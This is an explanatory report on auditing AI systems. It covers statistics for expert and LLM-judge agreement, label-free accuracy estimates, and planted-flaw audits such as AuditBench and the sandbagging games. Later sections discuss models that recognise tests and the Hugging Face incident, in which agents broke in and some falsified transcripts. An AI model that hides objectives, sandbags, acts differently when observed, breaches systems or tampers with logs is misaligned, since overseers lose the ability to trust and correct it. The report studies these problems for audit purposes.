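Raw agreement can make experts look more consistent than they are. Two people who each passed 90% of answers at random would agree on 82% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

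$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. Although the physicians in the German study had written rules and a reference answer, pairs of them agreed on only 84% of answers, with an average kappa of 0.61.

### When experts disagree

Suppose three experts mark 200 of the chatbot's answers. All three pass 150 and all three fail 26. They split on the other 24, with the majority passing 14 and failing 10. By majority vote the chatbot got 164 right, or 82%. That figure falls to 75% if an answer needs all three experts' approval, and rises to 87% if it needs only one's. The auditor should report all three figures and explain what the experts disagreed about.

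It also matters who dissented. If each expert sometimes dissented, the splits may be slips or close calls. If the same expert dissented every time for the same reason, the marking rules have probably left a question open.

In a small study, *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three trained examiners marked the same 15 answers from a mock Thai bar examination. They largely agreed on ten. The disagreement came from a question on which some candidates reached the right conclusion without citing the decisive section of the law, a case the official marking rules don't cover. Two examiners gave such answers 6 to 8 marks out of 10, while the third gave them 1 or 2. A majority vote would record these as good answers and hide the fact that a qualified examiner could fail them under the same rules.

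People can also genuinely disagree about hate speech. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examined posts on the border between hateful and merely offensive. Labellers had highlighted the words that decided their choice of label. Of the pairs who chose different labels, 73% had highlighted substantially overlapping words, and some had highlighted exactly the same ones. They seem to have noticed the same things but judged them differently. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on labelling, cites a finding that changing the panel's members altered 14% of verdicts on whether posts were toxic.

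Auditors also have to be careful about discarding odd results. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) gave six medical experts some control answers and dropped one whose marks didn't fit. This is a reasonable guard against careless marking, but the same rule could have removed the strict Thai examiner. *NUTMEG* (2025) warns that standard methods for rating markers can score a consistent minority view as poor work. Auditors should ask an outlying marker for their reasons before discarding the marks.

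### Automated judges

Paying experts to mark all 10,200 answers would be too expensive for most audits. The auditor could instead use an automated judge, a language model that marks another system's answers. The judge usually gets the question, the answer, and either a reference answer or the marking rules.

The best automated judges can agree with experts almost as closely as experts agree with each other. In the German study, a single physician's marks had a kappa of 0.71 with the consensus of the other nine. The best of nine automated judges, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 0.69 with the physicians' consensus, while the other eight ranged from 0.33 to 0.62. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) found that a jury of language models matched the main expert panels better than a second human panel did, although the second panel re-marked only 30 cases.

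Agreement between LLM judges and experts varies widely between tasks. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, found correlations of 0.40 to 0.94 between judges' and experts' scores in 13 studies, with a median of 0.69. Agreement can also vary within a task. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a comparison with clinicians in which the best of five judges reproduced human ratings on only some of eleven criteria.

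A judge whose scores correlate highly with experts' scores can still give an auditor the wrong pass rate. If it gave every answer four marks fewer than the experts did, it would rank the answers perfectly but fail far too many. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) found large errors of this kind when comparing 33 judge set-ups with people who had worked in the relevant occupations. Two smaller studies also compared pass rates. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) had clinicians and judges decide whether chatbots had responded cautiously enough to patients who left out details. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), two of its authors checked a judge's marking of answers about statutes.

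| Study | Answers that people passed | Answers that automated judges passed |
|---|---|---|
| Lyu and Thompson | 61% | 3% to 98% |
| Afrasyab | 52% and 70% (two clinicians) | 66% to 84% |
| *Beyond Case Law* | 72% | 62% |

Automated judges can therefore be too strict or too lenient, and no standard correction would fix both. The human figures also have weaknesses. Lyu and Thompson had only one worker's rating for each answer, so they couldn't tell whether the worker or the judge was mistaken. Afrasyab correctly concludes that judges are more permissive than the stricter clinician, but the other clinician's pass rate falls within the judges' range, and the comparison used only 50 answers.

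Judges may favour their own answers. When Philipp and colleagues had five models grade their own answers, four gave themselves pass rates 8 to 16 points higher than judges from other model families did. The auditor should therefore choose a judge from a different developer. The judges also rarely admitted uncertainty. Seven of the nine abstained on about 0.5% of answers or less overall, whereas the typical physician abstained on about 3% of answers to the easiest questions and 14% of answers to the hardest.

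Bellibatlu and colleagues found that rewording a judge's instructions can change its verdicts. The marked examples that many instructions include can change them too. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) found that when most of these examples were passes, measured accuracy on one benchmark rose by 26.8 points, although the answers hadn't changed. Mostly failing examples didn't lower it in the same way. A vendor that supplies its own judge could raise its score this way, even by accident, so the auditor should write the instructions.

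### Correcting the judge with human labels

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, showed how to combine a few human labels with many automated ones without assuming that the automated ones are right. For the insurer's chatbot, the method works like this:

1. The auditor sets aside a random 200 answers and runs the judge on the other 10,000. It passes 90% of them.
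2. Experts mark the 200 without seeing the judge's verdicts. They pass 164, or 82%.
3. The auditor runs the judge on the same 200. It passes 180, including 20 that the experts failed, and it fails 4 that the experts passed.
4. The auditor calculates how far the judge's pass rate is from the experts' on these 200. The difference is (20 − 4)/200, so the judge is 8 points too generous.
5. The auditor subtracts this from the judge's pass rate on the 10,000, which gives 90% − 8%, or 82%.

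If the judge had passed only 87% of the 10,000, the estimate would have been 79%, because the 200 would have appeared slightly easier than the rest.

The 95% interval is

$$\hat\theta \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat\sigma^2_{f-Y}}{n} + \frac{\hat\sigma^2_f}{N}}$$

where *f* is the judge's verdict (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail), *Y* is the experts' verdict, *n* is 200 and *N* is 10,000. The variance of the difference between the verdicts is 0.1136 and the variance of the judge's verdicts is 0.09, so the margin is plus or minus 4.7 points. With the experts' 200 labels alone, it would be 5.3 points. The auditor could have got the same improvement by asking the experts to mark about 56 more answers.

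The judge adds so little because it isn't very good. It agreed with the experts on 88% of answers, but it passed 20 of the 36 answers that the experts marked as failures, and its kappa is only 0.51. The table shows how the margin depends on the number of disagreements.

| Disagreements in the 200 answers | Margin with the method above | Margin with a tuned weight |
|---|---|---|
| 6 (5 passed only by the judge, 1 only by experts) | ±2.5 points | ±2.5 points |
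| 24 (20 and 4) | ±4.7 points | ±4.5 points |
| 40 (28 and 12) | ±6.1 points | ±5.2 points |

With 40 disagreements, the original method does worse than ignoring the judge. The last column uses a refinement from *PPI++* (2023), which gives the judge's verdicts less weight when they track the experts' poorly. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) writes the estimate as

$$\hat\theta = \lambda\,\bar f_{N} + \left(\bar Y_{n} - \lambda\,\bar f_{n}\right)$$

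where the bars are averages over the 10,000 or the 200 answers. A weight λ of 1 gives the original method, and 0 gives the human labels alone. With 24 disagreements, the best weight is about 0.68.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that for pass-or-fail marking, even the best such correction can't reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half if the judge is no more accurate at the task than the system it marks. This limit matters most when auditing the newest systems, which may be better than any available judge. Without a correction, a weaker judge can even rank systems backwards, because when a new system fixes mistakes that the judge also makes, the judge may mark the right answers wrong.

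In practice, prediction-powered estimates can save almost no human labelling. When Lyu and Thompson tried them on their workplace ratings, the typical estimate was no more precise than one from human labels alone.

The method also fails if the 200 answers aren't a random sample from the same records as the 10,000, for example because customers complained about all of them. The auditor can't use the same 200 labels both to adjust the judge and to correct it, because Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) found in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* that reusing training data this way makes the intervals too narrow. The method corrects the judge only to match the experts' labels, so any mistakes the experts share stay in the estimate.

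### Reusing the labels for another version

An auditor may want to use the same 200 labels again when the vendor updates its product. One formula seems to allow this:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p + \hat q_0 - 1}{\hat q_0 + \hat q_1 - 1}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the judge's pass rate, $\hat q_1$ is the share of right answers it passes (160 of 164, or 98%) and $\hat q_0$ is the share of wrong answers it fails (16 of 36, or 44%). For the current chatbot, the formula also gives 82%.

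Suppose the judge passes 94% of the new version's answers. Using the judge's old error rates, the formula gives an accuracy of 92%. But if the new version's mistakes are harder to spot and the judge catches only a quarter of them, the true accuracy is 84%, and most of the apparent improvement isn't real.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found that LLM judges were much better at distinguishing correct from incorrect answers to biology questions for one model than for another. Using the same judge error rates for both models produced a confident estimate that ranked the less accurate model higher. The auditor therefore needs some new human labels for each version.

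### Estimating accuracy with no new labels

Several methods need no labels for the new cases, though most need labelled cases from elsewhere, such as the vendor's test data.

| Method | Estimate of accuracy | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | The model's average stated probability of being right | The model is right as often as its confidence implies on the new cases |
| Confidence threshold | The share of new cases above a confidence level chosen on old labelled cases | The share above that level still matches the share the model gets right |
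| Reweighting | Accuracy on the old cases, with more weight on the kinds that are now common | The same inputs still lead to the same outcomes equally often |
| Agreement between models | How often separately trained models give the same answer | The models disagree about as often as one of them is wrong |

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proposed the threshold method. Suppose a model got 80% of the old cases right, and its confidence was above 0.7 on 80% of the old cases. If its confidence is above 0.7 on 72% of the new cases, the method estimates that it gets 72% of the new cases right.

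Garg and colleagues also proved that no method of this kind can work for every change in the data. Suppose that of 100 past borrowers, 50 repaid and 50 defaulted. Of those who repaid, 30 had steady jobs, compared with 5 of those who defaulted. A model that predicts repayment for everyone with a steady job and default for everyone else is correct for 75 of them. Among the next 100 borrowers, only 20 have steady jobs.

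- Borrowers with and without steady jobs may be as likely to repay as before. The model is then right about 72 or 73 of the new borrowers.
- Or defaults may have become more common, while repayers and defaulters are each as likely to have steady jobs as before. In that case 20 people repay, of whom 12 have steady jobs, and 80 default, of whom 8 do. The model is right about 84.

The lender's files look the same in both cases until the loans fall due, so no method that uses only those files can be right in both. The auditor therefore needs a reason to believe that one kind of change has happened rather than the other.

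In experiments by Garg and colleagues, the threshold method's estimates were usually within about 6 points of the true accuracy on blurred images or images from a different collection. When the images showed subtypes that the model hadn't seen in training, the average error was 7 to 18 points. On Amazon product reviews, estimates based on agreement between two models were off by 18 points, compared with less than 2 for the threshold method.

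In some recent studies, agreement between models tracked accuracy much more closely. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) tested three language models on guessing people's ethnicity from their names in eight settings. Ranking the settings by how often the models agreed gave almost the same order as ranking them by accuracy, with a correlation of 0.98. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) tested models on eye charts and compared each model's answers with the most common answer across all the models. One model matched the most common answer 97.2% of the time and was right 97.0% of the time, while another matched it 44.2% of the time and was right 43.0% of the time.

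The eye charts also show how agreement between models can mislead. The models tended to guess "right", and on one chart every symbol pointed right. If the symbols had pointed left, the same habit would have led the models to agree on wrong answers. The problem may be worse for the strongest systems, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites evidence that models' mistakes become more alike as models become more capable.

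A model's own confidence can't reveal mistakes that the model makes confidently, as Gorbett and Jana (2026) point out in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*. They instead measure how much probability a second model assigns to the answer, which helps unless the second model makes the same mistake. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) found that confidence scores became less reliable as tasks got harder, while agreement between a model's repeated answers stayed more reliable.

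It may be easier to rank systems without labels than to measure their accuracy. *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift* (2026) ranked six chest X-ray models on images from new hospitals, and its ranking had a correlation of up to 0.94 with the true one. Such a ranking could help a hospital choose between products, but it wouldn't show whether the best one was good enough to use.

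An auditor can use these methods to direct experts' time, for example by having them mark a larger share of the answers on which models disagree. The auditor should check a label-free estimate against some human labels before reporting it as the system's accuracy. At 82% accuracy, labelling fifty random answers would give a margin of error of about 11 points, which is wide, but narrow enough to expose an error as large as the one on the Amazon reviews.

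## Auditing general-purpose AI models

An expert can grade the answers of the insurer's chatbot because the policy documents settle most customers' questions. A general-purpose model may also write software, comfort a grieving person or work for hours as an agent, carrying out a task on a computer with little supervision. Many of these tasks have no list of right answers. No record shows what a model is disposed to do, such as whether it would lie to its users to finish a job. Some of the harms that worry people most, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, haven't happened, so an auditor can't count them.

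Auditors of general-purpose AI models may have no agreed criteria to audit against. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) points out that it is hard to predict how people will use or misuse these models, and that there is little agreement about which risks matter most.

### Planting flaws for auditors to find

Without knowing a model's flaws, nobody can tell whether an audit that found none was a good one. Researchers address this by training a flaw into a model and testing whether auditors can find it.

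In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to seek high scores from the automated raters used in its training, even by exploiting the raters' mistakes, and then gave it to four teams. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found this objective, and the team that could only query the model missed it, as Goyal and colleagues note. Four teams is a very small sample, and the result doesn't show whether the weights or the training data mattered more.

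Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, ran a much larger version with an AI agent as the auditor. They started with copies of a Meta model, Llama 3.3 70B, and planted one of 14 behaviours in each, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a country. For each behaviour, they trained some copies on conversations that demonstrated it and others on 40,000 invented documents that described the model as having it. Because the models often revealed the behaviour when asked, the researchers also trained them not to, again in two ways. This gave 56 models.

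The auditing agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then submitted ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right. With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best extra tool raised this to 58.0%. That tool used a second model to write many varied texts for the audited model to continue, outside the usual chat format.

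Tools that examined the model's internals did less well. On the easiest models, they raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. One tool, which altered the model's internal activity to make it more honest, cut success across all the models to 22.3%.

This seems to conflict with the 2025 experiment, in which the only team to fail was the one without the model's weights. But the AI auditor never had the training data, and it often used its tools poorly. Sheshadri and colleagues found that it sometimes ignored a useful tool, mistook noise for evidence, or guessed wrong despite good evidence. A more capable auditor might get more out of the same access. The best tool also had to bypass the chat format, which a customer's chat window doesn't allow.

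The agent's success also depended heavily on which behaviour the model had. With chat alone, the agent found an unusual concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but excessive deference to users in only 17. When Sheshadri and colleagues gave it transcripts from Petri, an automated testing tool, it found the deference in 41 runs and the concern for animals in only 37. An auditor who relies on one method can therefore miss flaws that another would catch.

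### From planted flaws to natural ones

The best tool found more than 80% of the behaviours that the researchers had planted with documents, but it helped much less with those they had planted through demonstrations. Natural flaws come from neither method, and nobody knows which kind of planted flaw they resemble, so auditors don't know which success rate to expect.

The auditors also knew that there was something to find, and somebody else knew the answer. A real auditor has neither advantage, and one with ten suspicions would have to work out which, if any, were right.

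Every model in *AuditBench* had a planted flaw, so the experiment couldn't measure how often the auditor would accuse a sound model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) addresses this by mixing sound models with ones that sandbag, meaning they deliberately do badly on a test. In a trial round, auditors had 40 person-hours to examine five models, two sandbagging and three unmodified. For the main round, the researchers gave the sound models odd but harmless behaviours, which made false accusations more likely.

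Finally, researchers can plant only the flaws they have thought of. The lie detectors tested by Goyal and colleagues also did much worse on kinds of lie they had not been trained on.

Planted flaws still help readers judge what a clean audit is worth. Suppose a team finds 58% of planted flaws and never accuses a sound model. A reader thinks a new model is as likely as not to have a hidden flaw, and the team finds none. The chance that the model has one falls from 50% to

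$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.42}{0.5 \times 0.42 + 0.5} \approx 30\%$$

If the team would find only a quarter of natural flaws, the chance falls only to 43%.

### The limit on rare failures

Suppose an auditor runs 300 independent tests and the model passes them all. If the model really fails in a share *p* of cases, the chance of 300 passes in a row is $(1-p)^{300}$. The highest failure rate that the tests can't rule out with 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%. For *n* tests, it is

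$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

which is about 1% for 300 tests. In other words, a model that fails once in every 100 cases would still pass all 300 tests about 5% of the time.

The auditor would need about 3,000 tests without a failure to support a claim that fewer than 1 in 1,000 replies are deceptive. A model that gives 10 million replies a day could still give 10,000 deceptive ones at that rate. The auditor would need 3 million such tests to rule out a failure rate above one in a million.

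These figures assume that somebody recognises every failure. The automated judge in the chatbot example caught only 16 of 36 wrong answers. If a judge caught deceptive replies at that rate, 300 apparent passes would rule out only failure rates above 2.2%. The figures also assume that the tests are independent. If the auditor made 300 tests by rewording 30 scenarios, the auditor may learn little more than from 30 tests, and 30 passes would rule out only failure rates above 9.5%.

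An auditor can look for rare failures more efficiently by testing the inputs most likely to cause them. But if this search finds no failures, the formula doesn't apply, because the inputs aren't a random sample of what users send.

### Models that recognise a test

The formula also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use. If a model recognises nine tests in ten and always behaves well when it does, only 30 of the 300 tests provide evidence about its ordinary behaviour. Its failure rate in use could again be as high as 9.5%. If it recognises every test, the results put no upper limit on that rate.

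Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes research by Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, which found that models adapt to the person they seem to be talking to. Transluce kept the tasks the same and changed the apparent identity of the user. The effects were small on average, but models gave more cautious answers to users who appeared to work at AI labs, with longer and more critical reasoning. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they had recognised the person. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that newer models no longer do this. An auditor therefore can't rely on the reasoning to find and discard the tests that the model noticed.

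Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, wants auditors to sample how a model behaves when it doesn't detect that it is being observed, for example by using records of real conversations. Steinhardt objects that such samples can't reveal a problem before it happens, which matters a great deal if a single failure could be disastrous.

### The Hugging Face investigation

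After an incident, an auditor can examine what a model did instead of guessing what it might do. For example, three outside investigators examined the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Two were staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one was from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits and published their findings as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

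The investigators agreed seven questions with OpenAI:

1. Which models took part, and did OpenAI intend them for release?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did the agents do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason about it?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they work together?
7. Did the design of the test contribute to their behaviour?

OpenAI asked for the last question. The agreement excluded from the investigation the extent of the security breach, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, and its plans to prevent another breach. OpenAI also set the dates, from 26 June to 13 July. Jackson and Ford (2026) call the limits of the investigation "terrifying" in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, and report that an OpenAI team had noticed an agent using a message board as early as late May.

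The investigators couldn't query the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated it. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators had no direct access to OpenAI's systems, but they could request datasets, and they interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. On their first two visits, they worked from about 285 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When they pointed out that these were incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and supplied a much broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300. OpenAI also gave them more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged.

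| What the investigators wanted to know | Evidence | What they could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Did the transcripts cover the agents involved? | They traced 100 random messages back to the agents that wrote them | Agents in the dataset wrote well over 95% of the messages, though parts of many transcripts were missing |
| Which models took part? | The transcripts | About 95% of the agents ran on the unreleased model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, though others may have played a small part |
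| Had agents altered the messages? | They searched the transcripts for attempts | Probably not, but they couldn't rule it out |
| Had agents falsified the transcripts? | They searched for commands that differed from the ones recorded | About 7% of transcripts contained some, all in small tests, and they couldn't rule out better-hidden changes |
| Had OpenAI removed anything from the transcripts? | OpenAI's assurance, and no visible gaps of that kind | They had to rely largely on OpenAI's word |

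The first check is a good model for other auditors because it used one set of records to test whether another was complete. The checks for tampering were harder. The agents believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts, and many had been looking for ways to change the transcripts. A daily hash of the logs, sent to an outsider, would have exposed later changes but not entries that an agent falsified when they were first recorded.

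Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so nobody could have read all the material in six days. The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol agents do most of the analysis and checked what they could by hand. These agents overlooked a large amount of data in one early draft and invented differences between two datasets in another analysis. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. One did not make clear that a plainly malicious act was malicious. GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the incident, and METR couldn't rule out that it had misled the investigators.

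METR took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000. OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond the general scope and terms of the work. OpenAI allowed thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, and METR paraphrased others. The report opens with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions.

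METR also admits to a conflict of interest. An auditor that depends on developers' invitations has a reason to be gentle even when it is unpaid. METR's investigators knew that their report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in, and this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, although they stand by their conclusions.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* isn't independent confirmation. OpenAI drew on the METR investigation for its own analysis and hired advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate the key findings in its report. METR didn't see OpenAI's report before publication and had no mandate to check it. Both reports describe the main model as a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, but METR attributes this to OpenAI, so OpenAI is the only source for that claim.

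The investigation depended on OpenAI's consent. Goyal and colleagues note that the incident didn't trigger California's reporting law, SB 53, which covers only "critical safety incidents" involving death, injury or catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation.

### Audit laws and voluntary commitments

Illinois has gone furthest towards making audits compulsory. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, requires developers of the most capable models to have an independent audit every year, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The coalition advised on the Illinois bill and supplied witnesses for the California ones, so it isn't a neutral observer.

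The federal measures are weaker. Newsday (2026) reported that President Trump signed an order in June 2026 that lets the government examine advanced models for national security risks before release, if the developer agrees. The draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) includes a part on transparency, independent verification and whistleblower protections.

On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers a company should have under the accord: internal controls that monitor its models, an internal team that checks those controls, an external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether they work, and an independent board committee that receives the reports. Trump called the accord morally binding,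 but it creates no new regulatory requirements.

| Measure | What it provides for | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly independent audits, with rules on access, keeping records and publishing results | Law |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Working groups to set standards for auditors, a state register, and a ban on AI audits by anyone not on it | Law |
| Virginia HB 797 | A study of how to license AI auditors, which could lead to a bill in early 2027 | Law, but only for the study |
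| Executive order, June 2026 | Federal security checks for up to a month before release | Voluntary |
| White House accord, September 2026 | An external auditor or evaluator to assess a company's controls | Voluntary |
| *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* | Independent verification, among other things | Draft |

None of these labels shows how thorough an audit was. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to make that clear. Brundage leads the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which promotes audits of the most capable models. The levels range from an audit of a system over a limited time to continuous checking that would remain reliable even if the developer tried to deceive the auditor. The Hugging Face investigation fell far short of the highest level because it lasted six days and relied on data that OpenAI supplied.

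### The dispute over compulsory audits

The Transparency Coalition compares AI auditors to accounting firms, which stake their reputations on the accounts they approve. Arthur Andersen collapsed after approving Enron's accounts. But an accountant can check a company's books against bank statements and invoices, and a fraud is usually discovered when the money runs out. An AI auditor has no such records to check a model's disposition against, and a bad audit might never be discovered.

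A better argument is that outsiders have fewer conflicts of interest than a developer's own staff and may notice different risks. The Center for Democracy and Technology accepts this, but warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that badly designed rules could do more to protect AI companies than people. It cites New York's hiring law, whose audit requirement seems too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much.

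Critics of the new measures object that no standard yet defines a rigorous audit of a general-purpose AI model. The missing standard matters less for the accord than for a claim that a model is safe, because the accord calls for an assessment of controls, and auditors can create ground truth for those. For example, an auditor could insert 100 transcripts of known misbehaviour into those a company monitors and count how many its staff and software catch. This test would have the same weakness as others that use planted flaws, but it would examine the control itself rather than the paperwork about it.

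There may also be too few people to do the work. *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (2026), a column in CPA Practice Advisor, argues that the Illinois law calls for a profession that doesn't exist. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team. He also says auditors need access to people above all, because a million documents are as useless to them as none. METR's investigators could question nine researchers, but still needed computing that few auditors could afford.

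Auditors' independence is just as uncertain. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the White House accord doesn't specify who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so a firm could help design a company's controls and then assess them. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assessments and would probably gain from rules that favour accredited firms, but the objection is sound because two companies could meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality.

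Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has offered to let outside evaluators work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams and the right to publish their findings. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that this was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Chiodo expects the evaluators to make friends with the staff and find it harder to criticise them.

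Anthropic would also keep the right to redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive information, but not to redact findings just because they are unfavourable. Edwards expects commercial and political pressures to determine what falls into those categories. A statement like METR's would help by letting the auditor warn readers that something important is missing without revealing what it is.

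## Reviewing documents and wording the audit's conclusion

An auditor who can't measure a system's effects on people can still examine how an organisation runs it. The evidence comes from documents, staff interviews and records of the organisation's own tests.

Suppose the employer in the hiring example has a written policy that recruiters must read every application the tool rejects. The document proves that somebody adopted the rule, interviews can show whether recruiters know about it, and logs can show whether they opened the 534 rejected applications. Even perfect logs wouldn't show that the policy helped anyone, because the auditor would also need to know how many rejections the recruiters overturned and how many qualified applicants they still missed.

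Records of internal tests have a similar limit. They can show that the vendor ran a test and got a certain result. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* suggests having staff repeat the calculation while the auditor watches, which would expose an invented figure but wouldn't reveal that the test data look nothing like the employer's applicants.

Reviewing the process can also uncover faults that tests miss. In *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) point out that an attack on a model's training data can be undetectable in the finished model. An auditor might still find the weakness by asking where the data came from and who could change it.

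### The AstraZeneca audit

In late 2021, the drug company AstraZeneca had a professional services firm audit how well it was following the ethical AI principles it had published a year earlier. Mökander and Floridi (2022), in *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing*, followed the company for 12 months as it prepared for and went through the audit. AstraZeneca funded Mökander's doctoral studentship, which the paper discloses.

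The auditors interviewed decision-makers and read sample documents, first for the company as a whole and then for selected projects. They did not review code, datasets or model outputs in detail. Even so, the audit lasted 14 weeks and took about 2,000 person-hours.

Interviews are a good way to find out whether rules have reached the people who are supposed to follow them. Mökander and Floridi found that during the audit, people in some parts of AstraZeneca still hadn't heard of the document explaining how to apply the principles. But the company had no full inventory of its AI systems, so the auditors relied on the business to pick the projects they examined and could easily have missed a badly run one. When they asked about one system's training data, an employee who had tried and failed to get the data from an outside partner told them to ask the partner themselves.

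The audit was far from testing a model. In another exchange, an employee complained that the auditors were discussing only assumptions and paperwork, and couldn't see what that had to do with AI. Mökander and Floridi defend the approach because it requires less confidential data and can improve the systems a company builds later. They accept that it can't establish the effects of systems that keep learning in use. But an audit that doesn't test outputs can't establish the effects of a system that never changes, either.

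A company can pass a process review while breaking the law. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* describes a privacy assessment that Google submitted to American regulators. The assessment suggested perfect compliance, but during the same period courts had ruled against Google in several cases, some of which suggested that it had violated federal wiretapping laws. Like AstraZeneca's audit, assessments of this kind compare a company with its own goals instead of an outside standard.

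### ISO/IEC 42001 certificates and SOC 2 reports

Vendors often support their claims with certificates, which are also mainly evidence of process. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. To be certified, a vendor must show that it has policies for AI, has made people responsible for them, assesses risks and corrects the problems it finds. The standard sets no minimum accuracy and no maximum gap between groups, so two certified vendors could sell hiring tools of very different quality.

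UKAS, Britain's national accreditation body, can accredit the certifiers by assessing them against a separate standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1. In September 2025 it listed seven certifiers, including Schellman, as close to accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001. UKAS checks the certifier and the certifier checks the vendor's management system, but neither measures how the vendor's tool treats applicants.

A SOC 2 report is an accountant's report on the controls that a service company uses to protect its systems and customers' data. It always covers security, and the company can add availability, confidentiality, privacy and processing integrity. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a particular date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period of months.

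Processing integrity, the SOC 2 category that sounds closest to accuracy, concerns whether a system processes data completely and correctly, as the company intended. A hiring tool that reliably delivered a biased model's scores could meet that requirement. A SOC 2 report is useful evidence that outsiders can't easily steal applicants' data or alter the tool's logs, but not that the tool picks qualified people or treats groups equally.

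### Outside assessment under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to carry out a conformity assessment, which shows that the system meets the Act's requirements, before selling it. In most areas the provider can do this assessment itself, but sometimes it has to use a notified body, an outside assessor authorised by a member state.

The table follows the European Commission's *Article 43*, which reproduces the original rules, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended them. The amendments came into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

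| High-risk system | Who assesses it | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics, if the provider fully applied recognised European standards or the EU's own specifications | The provider or a notified body, whichever the provider chooses | 2 December 2027 |
| Other biometrics | A notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| Employment, education, essential services, critical infrastructure, law enforcement, migration and justice | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
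| AI in products such as medical devices that already need safety approval | Whoever the product's own safety law requires | 2 August 2028 |

If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use a biometric system that needs an outside assessment, a public regulator assesses it instead of a notified body. If a product's safety law lets manufacturers avoid an outside assessment by following standards, a manufacturer that adds AI to the product can still do so, provided it also follows standards that cover all the AI Act's requirements.

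Without standards or official specifications to follow, every biometrics provider would need a notified body. The standards were late, but Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) notes that the new dates give the EU's standards committee time to publish them.

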